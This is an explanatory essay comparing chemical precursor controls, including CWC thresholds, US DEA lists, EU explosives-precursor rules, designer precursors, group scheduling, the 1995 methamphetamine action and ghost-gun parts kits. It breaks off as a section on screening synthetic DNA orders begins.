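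The table gives the yearly amounts above which a plant site must be declared and above which it can be inspected. Schedule 2 has two parts, and one entry in part A, marked with an asterisk, has lower thresholds than the others.

| Chemical | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
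| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a site to make a declaration if it produced more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year or expects to in the next. This threshold counts only production, so a factory that buys a Schedule 3 chemical and uses it up has nothing to declare under these rules. The Schedule 2 thresholds also count processing and consumption.

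The inspection threshold adds several chemicals together. If *q*ᵢ is the number of tonnes of chemical *i* that a site makes in a year, the site is open to inspection when

$$\sum_{i\,:\,q_i > 30} q_i > 200$$

A site that makes 150 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical and 60 tonnes of another is open to inspection because its total of 210 tonnes exceeds the 200-tonne threshold, although neither amount does alone.

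Companies send their declarations to a national authority, which forwards them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body. The OPCW chooses which sites to visit. A declared site may never be inspected, and some declared sites are not eligible for inspection, as the UK National Authority (2016) explains. Inspectors compare what they find with what the country declared.

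The convention also requires information about a large class of ordinary chemicals that appear in none of its schedules. India's national authority, NACWC, gives the threshold for most unscheduled organic chemicals as 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain certain elements. Deciding which chemicals belong in this class is difficult enough that OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes a flowchart for it.

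A threshold of 30 tonnes makes sense only against an opponent who needs a factory, as a government would to equip an army. The convention exists mainly so that governments can check on one another. Declarations and inspections at this scale do very little about a person with a few litres in a garage, so countries need criminal law and other controls for such cases.

### The American lists

The United States regulates drug precursors under the Controlled Substances Act, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces. Congress added the chemical controls in 1988 and extended them in 1993, bringing 40 chemicals under control. According to the DEA's *List I and List II Chemicals*, the aim was to combat diversion without interrupting legitimate commercial access to the chemicals.

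People use chemicals on both lists to manufacture controlled substances illegally, but those on List I are also important to the manufacture. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act* describes a system in which businesses register with DEA, keep detailed records and secure their stocks against theft. The difference between the lists matters most for registration. Companies that make, distribute, import or export List I chemicals must register, while those that deal only in List II chemicals generally don't have to.

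Chemicals on both lists are subject to further rules in a "regulated transaction", usually a sale, import or export above a set quantity. The seller must identify the customer, keep a record for two years and report suspicious orders to DEA. Importers and exporters usually have to notify DEA 15 days in advance. Householders rarely encounter these rules except when buying cold medicine. Some cold medicines contain a List I chemical, so American pharmacies keep them behind the counter, ask for identification, record the sale and limit how much one person may buy.

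A third list, the special surveillance list, covers laboratory supplies. The DEA last updated it in June 2025. The DEA's *Controlled Substance Schedules* (2025) quotes the legal definition, which covers chemicals, products, materials and equipment used to make controlled substances or listed chemicals. The list addresses more specifically the problem that Article 13 of the UN convention leaves open.

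Companies can sell items on the surveillance list without registering or recording the sale. But a company faces a civil penalty if a customer uses such an item, or tries to use it, for illegal manufacture and the company supplied it with reckless disregard for that use. Because recklessness is hard to prove, the statute allows it to be presumed in some cases. If the government warns a company in writing that a customer has put laboratory supplies to illegal use, and the company supplies that customer again two weeks or more later, a court presumes that the company was reckless unless it can show otherwise. The rule places little burden on honest suppliers, who need no licence to sell a flask, but it depends on the authorities already knowing about the customer.

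### The European rules on explosives precursors

Regulation 2019/1148 focuses on what private individuals can buy, while the other three regimes mainly concern companies. It does this because people who make explosives at home often start with ordinary consumer products. The regulation, which has applied since February 2021, divides substances into two lists. Annex I covers restricted precursors, which members of the public may not buy, bring into a country, possess or use above a set concentration. Annex II covers substances that anyone may buy. Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving substances on either list, including Annex I products below the concentration limit.

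The regulation divides buyers into three groups. Economic operators resell precursors. Professional users have a demonstrable need for a precursor in their trade, business or profession and don't pass it on. Everyone else is a member of the general public. Farming counts as a profession, even if it is part-time and whatever the size of the land. Professional status depends on the particular substance, so a sign painter who needs one restricted precursor for work isn't automatically entitled to the others.

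Countries may license private buyers as an exception to the ban, but only for some substances and only up to a second, higher limit. Suppose a cleaning fluid has a lower limit of 10 per cent and an upper limit of 20 per cent. Anyone may buy it at 8 per cent. At 15 per cent, a private buyer needs a licence, which their country may not offer. At 25 per cent, no private buyer may have it, though a cleaning company with a real need can. The European Union ended licensing for four substances because it found that private people had no legitimate use for them above the lower limit.

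Most governments have chosen the stricter option. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) covers the 27 member states and Norway. It lists a prohibition for 17 of them and a licensing regime for eight, and doesn't state the choice for the other three. Among the licensing countries, Portugal issues licences for only one substance, Slovakia for three and Sweden for four. A hobbyist's rights therefore depend a good deal on where they live, although the regulation was partly meant to make the rules more uniform.

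Online marketplaces only connect buyers with sellers, so they don't have to check each customer's identity. But they must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and must report them. The European Union has said this doesn't create a general duty to monitor everything their users do, and a marketplace with reasonable procedures isn't liable for transactions it misses.

The Commission can change concentration limits and add substances to the reporting list without a new law, as long as Parliament and the member states' governments don't object. Adding a substance to the restricted list requires a new law. This division seems sensible, since a ban can stop ordinary buyers from getting a product, while a reporting duty barely affects them. But the faster power made little difference in the regulation's early years. The European Commission's *Delegated acts of the Commission under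 Regulation 2019/1148* (2023) records that the Commission considered some new substances between July 2019 and October 2023 and never found it necessary to act.

A wider revision may follow. The European Commission consulted the public between March and June 2025, asking in *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* about costs, effects on fundamental rights and the threat from alternative precursors. Its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 lists a review of the regulation among the key actions.

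### The four regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers a duty | Main duties | Ordinary users | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 UN convention | Trade in a Table I or Table II substance | Governments monitor trade; exporting countries send notices for Table I on request | No direct duties; national law decides | National authorities, with INCB monitoring |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making a scheduled chemical above a yearly amount; for Schedule 2, also processing or consuming it | Plant sites declare and accept inspections | Almost unaffected, except that Schedule 1 chemicals are out of reach | National authorities and OPCW |
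| US chemical lists | A regulated transaction in a listed chemical, or reckless supply of laboratory goods | Registration for List I; identification, records and reports for both lists | Mostly unaffected; identification and purchase limits for some medicines | DEA |
| EU Regulation 2019/1148 | Sale of a listed substance, with a ban on private use above a concentration limit | Sellers check buyers, keep records and report suspicions | No restricted precursors without a licence; free purchase of the rest | National inspection authorities, with contact points for reports |

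The UN and chemical weapons treaties apply to individuals only through national law, so the same treaty can restrict people tightly in one country and barely at all in another. The American and European rules bind sellers directly. Sellers see customers whom no inspector will meet, but they also have a financial interest in making the sale.

### Checking the buyer

Customer identification makes it harder to buy a precursor anonymously. Under the European Union regulation, a business that sells a restricted precursor to a professional must ask for proof of identity, details of the company and the intended use. It must then judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. For example, it should question a bakery that orders a product used only in metalworking. The seller can skip the request for a customer it has verified within the past year, provided the new order doesn't differ significantly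 from earlier ones.

The seller must also report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, even if it has refused the sale. Grounds for suspicion include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, and quantities or combinations that are uncommon for legitimate purposes. Most of the regulation deals with one substance at a time, but under this rule a shop assistant is supposed to notice when two products that are unremarkable separately make an odd purchase together. That takes some knowledge of chemistry or of the customers' trades, so the regulation requires sellers to instruct their staff.

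Licensing moves the investigation of a buyer from the shop to an authority with more time and information. The authority considers whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker product or an alternative would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the European Union. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts at most three years, and the seller writes the amount of each purchase on it, which creates a record of the holder's purchases.

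Applying for a licence takes time, requires giving up some privacy and sometimes involves a fee. A furniture restorer who needs one bottle a year may well give up. Licensing therefore discourages some lawful use even when no application is refused, and a count of refusals would not include this effect.

European sellers keep customers' details for 18 months so that investigators can find out who bought the ingredients for a bomb, even if it was made long after the purchase. Keeping records doesn't block any purchase, but it may deter buyers who expect an investigation. Because the records also contain personal information about thousands of innocent customers, the regulation limits how long sellers must keep them and subjects them to data protection law.

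### Setting a limit

Quantity thresholds and concentration limits spare most lawful users from these checks. A threshold exempts small amounts, so it works best when lawful users need much less than offenders do, as with households and industrial-scale drug producers. If offenders need no more than an ordinary customer does, a threshold low enough to cover them will also cover ordinary customers.

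A concentration limit restricts how strong a product sold to the public can be, whatever the size of the bottle. Private buyers can still get the weaker version without showing a document or giving a reason. This works only if the lawful use needs a lower concentration than the harmful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stain remover works at 5 per cent and becomes dangerous only above 30. With a limit of 10 per cent, laundries and households could still use it to remove stains. If the stain remover needed 40 per cent to work, no limit could separate the two uses, and the legislator would have to choose between banning the product, requiring a licence and leaving it unrestricted.

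Concentration limits are easier to apply than judgements about intent, because a manufacturer can measure the concentration once and print it on the label. They are also somewhat arbitrary, because a tiny difference in strength near the limit completely changes a buyer's legal position. European legislators accept this at the upper limit partly because they believe private users can get the same effect from weaker products or alternatives. Whether they can depends on the substance, and the answer may change as products change.

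### How well the controls work

The evidence that controls work is strongest for international trade in listed drug precursors. In its report for 2018, INCB described diversion from that trade as low and credited the treaty's rules and PEN Online with keeping it low. But INCB could count only detected diversion, and its finding is weak evidence about domestic sales or traffickers who had switched to unlisted chemicals. INCB was also urging governments to cooperate voluntarily with industry and to investigate stopped shipments.

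The record on explosives precursors is mixed. The European Union concluded in 2019 that its 2013 regulation had helped reduce the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from getting precursors. The European Commission names five attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. All five came after the 2013 rules began to apply. They prove that the rules could fail, but a list of attacks doesn't count the other people who gave up, bought something less effective or came to the attention of the police because a seller made a report.

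Member states now send the Commission yearly counts of suspicious transactions, thefts, licence applications and inspections. These numbers show whether officials and sellers are complying with the regulation, but they are a poor measure of safety. Reports could double in a year because there are more criminals or because shop assistants are better trained.

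## What happens when a controlled ingredient is replaced by another

Most precursor laws apply to named substances. When one substance is controlled, an illicit producer may switch to another that serves the same purpose, a response regulators call substitution.

If a town banned the sale of sugar to stop people from baking cakes at home, some bakers would give up, but others would buy honey, and they would try syrup if the council banned honey too. Bakers need a sweetener, and sugar is only one option. Image generators are similarly hard to control because many combinations of concepts can express one theme. The ban on sugar may still achieve quite a lot if honey costs four times as much and makes a heavy cake.

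### Precursors made to avoid the list

Some substitutes are ordinary industrial chemicals, but others are made only to get round the controls. INCB calls these "designer precursors". They are close chemical relatives of controlled precursors and usually have no recognised lawful use. In the cake example, a designer precursor would be a sweetener that nobody made until the council banned sugar.

Unlisted chemicals have become common, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2025). In the year to 1 November 2024, governments used an INCB system to notify one another of more than 500 seizures and other incidents. These involved 147 chemicals, of which only 18, or about 12 per cent, were under international control. Sixty-six governments have reported seizing chemicals outside the two international tables, and some 50 countries have placed at least one such chemical under national control.

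The 12 per cent is a share of the kinds of chemicals, so one that turned up once in a small bottle counts as much as one that police seized by the tonne. Officials also report only what they recognise. By the same date, only 115 of the 191 member countries had submitted the separate yearly return that the treaty requires, and several of those forms were incomplete. The figures are good evidence that traffickers use many unlisted chemicals, but they don't measure what share of illicit drugs is made from those chemicals.

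Designer precursors also weaken the older laws, which legislators wrote to stop diversion from lawful trade. When a substance has no lawful trade, comparing orders with what legitimate companies need is of little help, but a government can ban the substance with almost no harm to legitimate businesses or users.

### Adding substances one at a time

The obvious response to a substitute is to add it to the list. A trader can then look up its name and know whether the rules apply, but listing is slow. An official evaluation from 2020 found that criminals could "tweak some molecules" each time the European Union listed a substance, often in less time than the authorities needed to list the next one. The European Commission cites this finding in its proposal for new drug-precursor rules, which is now before the European Parliament.

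On 19 March 2024 the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add 18 precursors to Table I. The controls did not take effect until 3 December, because they apply only 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates the decision to governments. The new entries also need their own customs codes, which will not officially appear until 2028, so INCB has asked countries to use interim codes.

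A simple model shows why speed matters. Let *S* be the number of months a producer needs to find a replacement after a ban, and *L* the number of months the authorities then need to ban the replacement. If this cycle repeats, the share of time in which the producer has no unlisted ingredient is

$$\frac{S}{S+L}$$

With invented values of 3 months for the producers' switching time (*S*) and 12 months for the authorities' delay (*L*), the ban disrupts production for a fifth of the time. If the authorities halve their delay to 6 months, the share rises to a third. But if producers hear of a ban in advance and prepare for it, *S* falls to zero and there is no disruption, however quickly the authorities work. The model is too pessimistic because it assumes an endless supply of equally good substitutes. Real substitutes may be more expensive or harder to use, and a list can do lasting good by leaving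 producers with only the poor ones.

Authorities still list substances individually, partly because the procedure already exists. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) assessed nine precursors in 2025 and reports that controls on them would apply from 18 September 2026, with a four-month transition period for industry (EUDA, 2026). In the same month China raised the number of chemicals that need a permit for export to the United States, Mexico and Canada from 16 to 18, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). A separate list of 41 chemicals covers exports to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exports of the listed chemicals to other countries need no such permit. Limiting the rule to a few destinations spares most lawful trade, but the control then depends on exporters stating the real destination.

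The latest additions by the Commission on Narcotic Drugs are finished drugs. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026) describes the March 2026 decisions on three new psychoactive substances, recent drugs that the older lists didn't cover. At the same session, the American delegate complained that traffickers were adapting and called the international scheduling system inadequate, according to informal notes on CND Blog (2026). The delegate's immediate concern was substances mixed into illicit drugs, not precursors, but keeping a precursor list up to date is similarly difficult.

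### Listing whole families

Group scheduling is meant to get ahead of producers by listing related substances together, including some that nobody has yet misused. In 2022 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted Resolution 65/3 on unlisted chemicals and designer precursors, and has since recommended controls on families of related chemicals. The European Union endorsed INCB's use of this approach in *EU Statement at CND69 on International Narcotics Control Board* (2026), issued by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

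The March 2024 vote was an early use of group scheduling at the UN. Sixteen of the 18 new entries belong to two series of closely related designer precursors, none of which has a known lawful use or regular trade. INCB proposed listing the relatives in a footnote to the parent substance, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs agreed. This is a cautious form of group scheduling because the footnote names each relative, so the listing doesn't cover any relative left out of the footnote.

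A generic definition goes further by describing a basic chemical structure and the changes to it that are also controlled, so no one has to name each member. China already does something like this for finished drugs. As of July 2026, it controlled 412 non-medicinal drugs individually, plus three entire categories, according to Xinhua's *China places 16 more narcotic, psychotropic substances under control* (2026).

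The difficulty is deciding how wide to make the definition. Suppose a structure has three places where a chemist could make a change, and the definition allows four alternatives at each place. It covers

$$4^3 = 64$$

substances. If the definition covers five places instead of three, the number is 4⁵, or 1,024. A few more words in a regulation can therefore bring in hundreds of substances, and some of them may turn out to be useful in a medicine or a dye. Customs laboratories also have to be able to recognise them.

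When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it considered a broad version that would have allowed many changes to each basic structure, but some member states objected that they might not be able to cope with the work. The Commission preferred a narrower version with a limited number of precisely defined changes, which it expected to achieve largely the same results. It estimated that enforcement costs would rise by about 10 per cent and that companies would spend a one-time total of about 7.7 million euros checking that they don't sell any of the newly listed substances. Roughly 4,000 companies held a licence or registration to trade in drug precursors in 2023, so if they bore the whole cost, each would pay a little under 2,000 euros.

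Companies supported action against designer precursors but wanted a clear identifier for every banned substance, ideally a registry number that a computer can check. A generic definition provides these poorly because it also covers substances that nobody has made, which have no registry numbers. Under the proposal, the EU drugs agency would run a repository where companies could look up whether a substance falls within a listed group. This brings back some of the work of naming substances, but a substance missing from the repository would still be banned if the definition covered it.

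The proposal also reverses the usual presumption for designer precursors by putting them in their own category and banning their trade, possession and use from the start. Researchers could use small quantities after notifying the authorities, while larger quantities or other lawful uses would need a licence. If someone discovers a real commercial use, the Commission and member states would consider moving the substance to another category or exempting it. This seems a reasonable way to handle mistakes, but a company has less reason to look for a new use when it needs official permission to handle the substance.

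The proposed EU rules on drug precursors are not yet law. In *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, Bąkowski (2026) writes that the present system of listing substances individually has run into challenges as drug markets developed. The Brussels Times reported that the draft backed by two parliamentary committees in November 2026 would ban designer precursors and include safeguards for research. If adopted, the Commission's text would give authorities and companies three years to prepare before the new rules applied. It would also let the Commission use an urgent procedure to change the lists, which should help with later substitutes.

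### Watching goods that are not on the list

Voluntary watch lists are meant for cases where a government suspects that traffickers use a chemical but doesn't want to put every honest buyer through the controls. INCB keeps an international special surveillance list of chemicals that are known to be used in illicit drug production but fall outside the treaty's tables. It covers individual substances and some groups of related ones. Companies that deal in a listed chemical may be asked to watch for unusual orders, but the list itself creates no legal duty.

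Only governments can see the international list, according to INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. A public list would show traffickers which uncontrolled chemicals are useful. But sellers are best placed to notice an odd order, and they can act on the list only if their government passes on the relevant part. Sharing the list more widely makes it more useful to sellers but also easier for traffickers to obtain.

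INCB's voluntary export notices for unlisted chemicals reach only some countries. In its report for 2024, INCB counted 42 exporting and importing governments that used this system, against 145 countries that regularly used PEN Online. Exporters' notices reached 66 importing governments. The notices are useful, but a trafficker's supplier may well be in a country that doesn't take part. The system also doesn't give officials any power to stop goods beyond what their national law provides.

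Catch-all controls address that gap by covering unlisted goods when the supplier knows or suspects that the buyer intends a prohibited use. Switching to an unlisted substance therefore does not by itself exempt the sale. In the baking example, the council could forbid shopkeepers to sell honey to a customer who has said it is for a cake, without banning honey altogether.

The weak point is deciding how much a supplier must know to be liable. Few customers with a criminal purpose explain it, and a supplier who asks no questions may know nothing. If mere suspicion is enough, cautious companies may turn away unusual but innocent customers, such as a small laboratory with a new project, but prosecutors will seldom succeed if they must prove knowledge. The American presumption of recklessness after an official warning eases this problem, but only for customers the authorities have already identified.

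The term also covers weaker arrangements. The European Parliament notes that companies currently have no binding duties under European law for unlisted drug precursors, although national authorities may act against suspicious transactions. The 2020 evaluation recommended a stronger catch-all clause. The Commission explains that under its proposal, authorities could seize listed precursors inside the European Union for a limited time, and member states could adopt stricter rules for unlisted ones in external trade, such as temporary detention. A power to detain shipments is more definite than a duty to be suspicious, but officials can use it only on shipments that have already caught their attention.

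### Prohibiting a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest in prohibiting substances without naming them. It treats every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers substances invented after governments signed the treaty, so a government can't make a weapon lawful by choosing an unlisted ingredient.

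In the cake example, the council would forbid anyone to keep any ingredient to bake a cake. Keeping honey for tea would remain legal. The condition about type and quantity gives inspectors something they can measure, because someone who claims to keep honey for tea would find it hard to justify having forty kilograms.

The general purpose criterion can't replace the convention's schedules, though. It determines what is illegal but is little help to an inspector choosing which of thousands of factories to visit, and a shop assistant can't tell a customer's purpose from a label. A government that uses an unlisted chemical for a weapon breaks the treaty as clearly as one that uses a listed chemical, but it may be less likely to get caught.

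Purpose is also harder to prove when the quantity is small. A factory can produce far more than its supposed customers could use, but a single bottle fits almost any explanation. The purpose criterion therefore suits a treaty on national weapons programmes better than a pharmacy counter, where the law has to work before anyone knows what the customer intends.

| Legal answer | What it covers | Main weakness |
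|---|---|---|
| Individual listing | Named substances | Producers may switch faster than authorities can list |
| Group scheduling | Named relatives, or every substance that fits a definition | Wide definitions burden lawful users and are hard to enforce |
| Voluntary watch list | Suspected substances outside the controls | Nobody has to act on it |
| Catch-all control | Unlisted goods with a known or suspected prohibited use | Someone must notice the use |
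| General purpose criterion | Anything intended for the prohibited purpose | Intention is hard to prove, and the criterion does not direct inspections |

### The American action of 1995

Substitution is a reason to expect controls to wear off, but how quickly they do so has to be measured. The best-known study, Dobkin and Nicosia's *The War on Drugs* (2009), examines the American government's action against the supply of methamphetamine precursors in mid-1995. It compares the drug's price and purity, and records of hospital admissions, treatment and arrests, before and after the action.

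| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35 per cent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
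| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 per cent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

At 20 per cent purity, a gram contained less than a quarter of the drug it had contained before. Use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. Yet Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which is some evidence against the idea that less methamphetamine means less crime of other kinds.

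The price returned to its old level much sooner than the purity did. Sellers can respond to a shortage by diluting the drug as well as by charging more, so a quick return to the old price is poor evidence that supply had recovered. Researchers who tracked only prices might have concluded that the action had failed by the autumn.

Dobkin and Nicosia suggest that this may have been the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illicit drug, in a passage from the paper's conclusion quoted by Shostack in *It's hard to change a market*. They attribute the success to a highly concentrated market for the inputs and warn that it may be hard to repeat with drugs whose supply is less centralised. They also find it disappointing that the effect was temporary.

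### What caused the changes

The evidence that the 1995 action had a causal effect is strong in the short run. Price, purity, hospital admissions and arrests come from different kinds of records, and something else is unlikely to have moved them all so sharply at once. But the action affected the whole country, which leaves no unaffected region for comparison. Other causes could also have contributed more as time passed, so a before-and-after comparison is considerably less persuasive by the eighteenth month than in the first.

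Use had been rising before the action, so hospital admissions might have kept rising without the action. If so, a return to the level of early 1995 could still be an improvement on what would have happened, and the common summary that the effect vanished within 18 months may be slightly too harsh. How much depends on how long the rise would have continued, which nobody can observe.

The recovery in drug supply doesn't prove that producers switched ingredients. They may instead have found new suppliers of the old ones, or lost customers to producers who were never affected. All three would restore the supply, but they call for different remedies. For example, controlling more ingredients helps against substitution but not against new suppliers of the old ingredients.

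A later study, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), had a better basis for comparison. Many American states had passed laws at different times on over-the-counter medicines that people could use to make methamphetamine, so the study could compare changes in states that already had a law with changes in states that didn't yet have one. An event that affected the whole country would show up in both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the laws. The study estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36 per cent.

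A fall in the number of laboratories is good in itself, because fewer people live next to one. It is weaker evidence about the amount of the drug on sale, since the laboratories that close may be small and larger producers elsewhere may supply their customers. Comparisons between states could also mislead if some laboratories moved across a border. That would lower the count in one state and raise it in another, making the laws look more effective than they were for the country as a whole.

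Some restrictions on supply seem to last. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Adam Soliman said that when the authorities cracked down on a single doctor who overprescribed opioids, the county's supply of prescription opioids fell by about 10 per cent, and the reduction grew over time. Where legal supply fell, the price of diverted pills rose by perhaps 30 to 40 per cent.

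These were finished medicines, not precursors, so the result doesn't establish how long the effects of precursor controls last. It does show that the effects of a supply restriction can last longer than a few months. They may have lasted here because prescribers need a licence and years of training, which makes a doctor harder to replace than a chemical. The price rise doesn't show what the former customers did next, and some may have turned to other drugs.

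### Delay, cost and prevention

Controls on ingredients can have three effects that are easy to confuse. They can delay production while producers look for a replacement, raise its cost for as long as the replacement is worse or more expensive, or prevent some production because would-be producers give up. The 1995 action clearly caused a delay and a period of high prices. It may also have prevented some people from ever starting to use methamphetamine, but total admissions and arrests don't show whether people never started or only stopped for a year.

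Delay can still be valuable. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that hospital admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months. The average reduction would be 25 per cent, and the number of admissions avoided would be

$$0.25 \times 18 = 4.5$$

months' worth at the old rate. Those patients benefited even if the market later recovered completely. Whether that justified the action depends on what it cost and on whether the admissions were avoided or only postponed.

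Higher costs matter most for producers who were barely managing before. In the cake example, a family that bakes twice a year may stop when sugar disappears from the shops, while a bakery with regular customers will be delayed only until it finds a new sweetener, and will then charge more. If the bakery made most of the cakes, the number of kitchens that bake could fall sharply while the number of cakes barely changes.

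## How the law treats kits, mixtures and divided orders

A town that controls sugar, honey and syrup is still regulating one ingredient at a time. A cake also needs flour and eggs, and the council's real objection is to someone having all of them in one kitchen. Some laws regulate such combinations directly. They must specify when a set of unassembled parts counts as the finished product, and they depend on someone being able to see the whole set.

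### Weapons kept in separate parts

Some chemical weapons consist of two or more chemicals that stay apart until someone uses the weapon. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention counts each component as a chemical weapon, assembled or not and wherever the owner stores it. If the convention banned only the finished poison, a government could keep the components in different depots and truthfully deny having any chemical weapons. The convention treats a toxic chemical and the equipment for delivering it the same way.

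The treaty text that OPCW publishes also defines the "key component" of such a weapon as the precursor that does most to determine how toxic the final product is and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals. Under the treaty's rules on the *Order of destruction*, a country that must destroy some of the key component must also destroy a matching quantity of the other component, calculated from the ratio in which the weapon uses them.

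Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon uses two units of the key component for every unit of the partner, and that a country declares 100 units of the key component and 70 of the partner. The key component requires only 50 units of the partner, so the country must destroy the other 20 within the first two years. After that, for every 10 units of the key component it destroys, it must also destroy 5 units of the partner. This prevents a country from destroying one component while keeping a full stock of the other.

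Under the general purpose criterion, a factory that stocks a partner chemical for ordinary industrial uses doesn't own a chemical weapon, as long as the type and quantity fit those uses. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* describes the condition on type and quantity as a guard against abuse of the test of intention. A rule against owning anything that *could* form part of a weapon would need no evidence of intention, but it would cover a good part of the chemical industry.

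### When a box of parts is already a firearm

Under American firearms law, by contrast, whether parts are regulated depends mainly on how close they are to being finished. The Gun Control Act of 1968 regulates the sale of "firearms". Its definition includes weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, and the frame or receiver, the main part of a gun that holds the others. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) adopted a rule that applied this definition to some parts kits and some unfinished frames and receivers. Sellers of covered kits need a federal licence and must check buyers' backgrounds, record sales and make sure the guns have serial numbers, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

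Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that the ATF had gone beyond the statute. On 26 March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). The challenge was "facial", meaning that it attacked the whole rule rather than its application to a particular product, so the Court had to decide only whether the statute covers at least some of these products. It held that the act covers "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers" (quoted in The New Republic, *The Supreme Court's Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns*).

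Gorsuch starts from how people talk about things they make. Words such as "novel" and "table" are what the opinion calls artifact nouns, which name a human creation, usually by what it is for. A writer can ask a friend to comment on her novel before she has finished it, and someone who buys a flat-pack table will call it a table while it is still in pieces. In the same way, "weapon" can include a weapon that somebody still has to assemble. The statute's wording supports this, because a definition that includes things a person can readily convert must include some things that don't work yet.

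Gorsuch accepted that the argument has a limit. Just as nobody would call a tree a table, nobody would call a set of parts a weapon if it were too incomplete or took too much work to assemble. The Court didn't say where that limit lies. The ATF's rule weighs several factors, including the time, skill, equipment and expense involved, so whether a given product counts as a weapon is a matter of degree.

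Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that, under the statute, a part that still needs work is not yet a frame or receiver, and a box of parts is not yet a weapon. History gives this reading some support. The previous federal law, from 1938, covered every part of a firearm, and Congress abandoned that approach in 1968 because controlling each small part had proved impractical. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* similarly objects that the rule extended the definition to items it had not previously covered. Justice Samuel Alito dissented on procedural grounds, objecting that the majority had decided the case under a demanding test for facial challenges that the parties hadn't argued about.

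The examples of the novel and the table are convincing about ordinary speech, but less so as a guide for a seller who could go to prison for misjudging how unfinished a product is. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately about people who might break the law without knowing that the rule covered their product. The decision holds only that the statute permits such a rule, so the ATF doesn't have to keep it and a later administration could narrow it.

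### Purchases spread over several sellers

A kit is a fairly easy case because one company chooses the parts and knows what they make. When a customer buys the parts from several shops, the customer may be the only one who knows what the parts make.

One legal response is a cumulative limit, which adds up a person's purchases over a period. American chemical law does this for some substances, so that several sales to the same customer within a month can count as one regulated transaction. If *q*ⱼ is the amount a customer buys from seller *j* and *L* is the limit, the law requires

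$$\sum_j q_j \le L$$

but each seller can check only that its own *q*ⱼ is no more than *L*.

Suppose the town limits each resident to 10 units of sugar a month, and one resident buys from three shops.

| Sale | Units sold | Total in the shop's own book | Total in a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second shop | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Third shop | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Each shop's book shows the customer well within the limit. The second sale takes the total in the shared record past 10, so a shopkeeper who checks that record first can refuse the sale or offer only 4 units. If the shops send in their books at the end of the month, the council learns about the 15 units after the customer already has them, which can still help an investigator but is too late to enforce the limit.

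Many American states link pharmacies through a shared electronic record, so a pharmacist can see a customer's recent purchases elsewhere before selling more cold medicine that contains a listed chemical. The European licence for explosives precursors is a simpler shared record, which the buyer carries from seller to seller. Both records give a reliable total of a buyer's purchases only if sellers identify the buyer correctly.

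Suspicious transaction reports, by contrast, need no fixed limit, since a seller can report a small purchase that makes no sense for that customer. Under the European rules, sellers send these reports to a national contact point, where an official may notice that two shops have reported the same person. This system also exposes far less about other customers, because records of ordinary sales stay in the shop's own files. But the official sees only what some seller found odd, and three shopkeepers who each sold a modest amount of sugar would have had nothing to report.

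Combinations of different products are harder to watch than repeated purchases of one. To enforce the limit on sugar, the council only has to add. To notice that someone is collecting sugar, flour and eggs, it needs a record that links all three, and it has to decide in advance which sets matter. Among 40 products there are

$$\frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$$

pairs and 9,880 sets of three, nearly all of them innocent. A public list of the sets that matter would also tell people what to combine, so such a list has the same problem as INCB's restricted watch list. This is probably why the European regulation leaves unusual combinations to the judgement of sellers and doesn't try to define them.

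### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists used to spend weeks copying and altering natural DNA. Now they often send a sequence to a company that makes the DNA for them. They use it for work such as developing medicines and crops. Almost every order is harmless, but a few sequences come from dangerous organisms, so many suppliers screen their orders.

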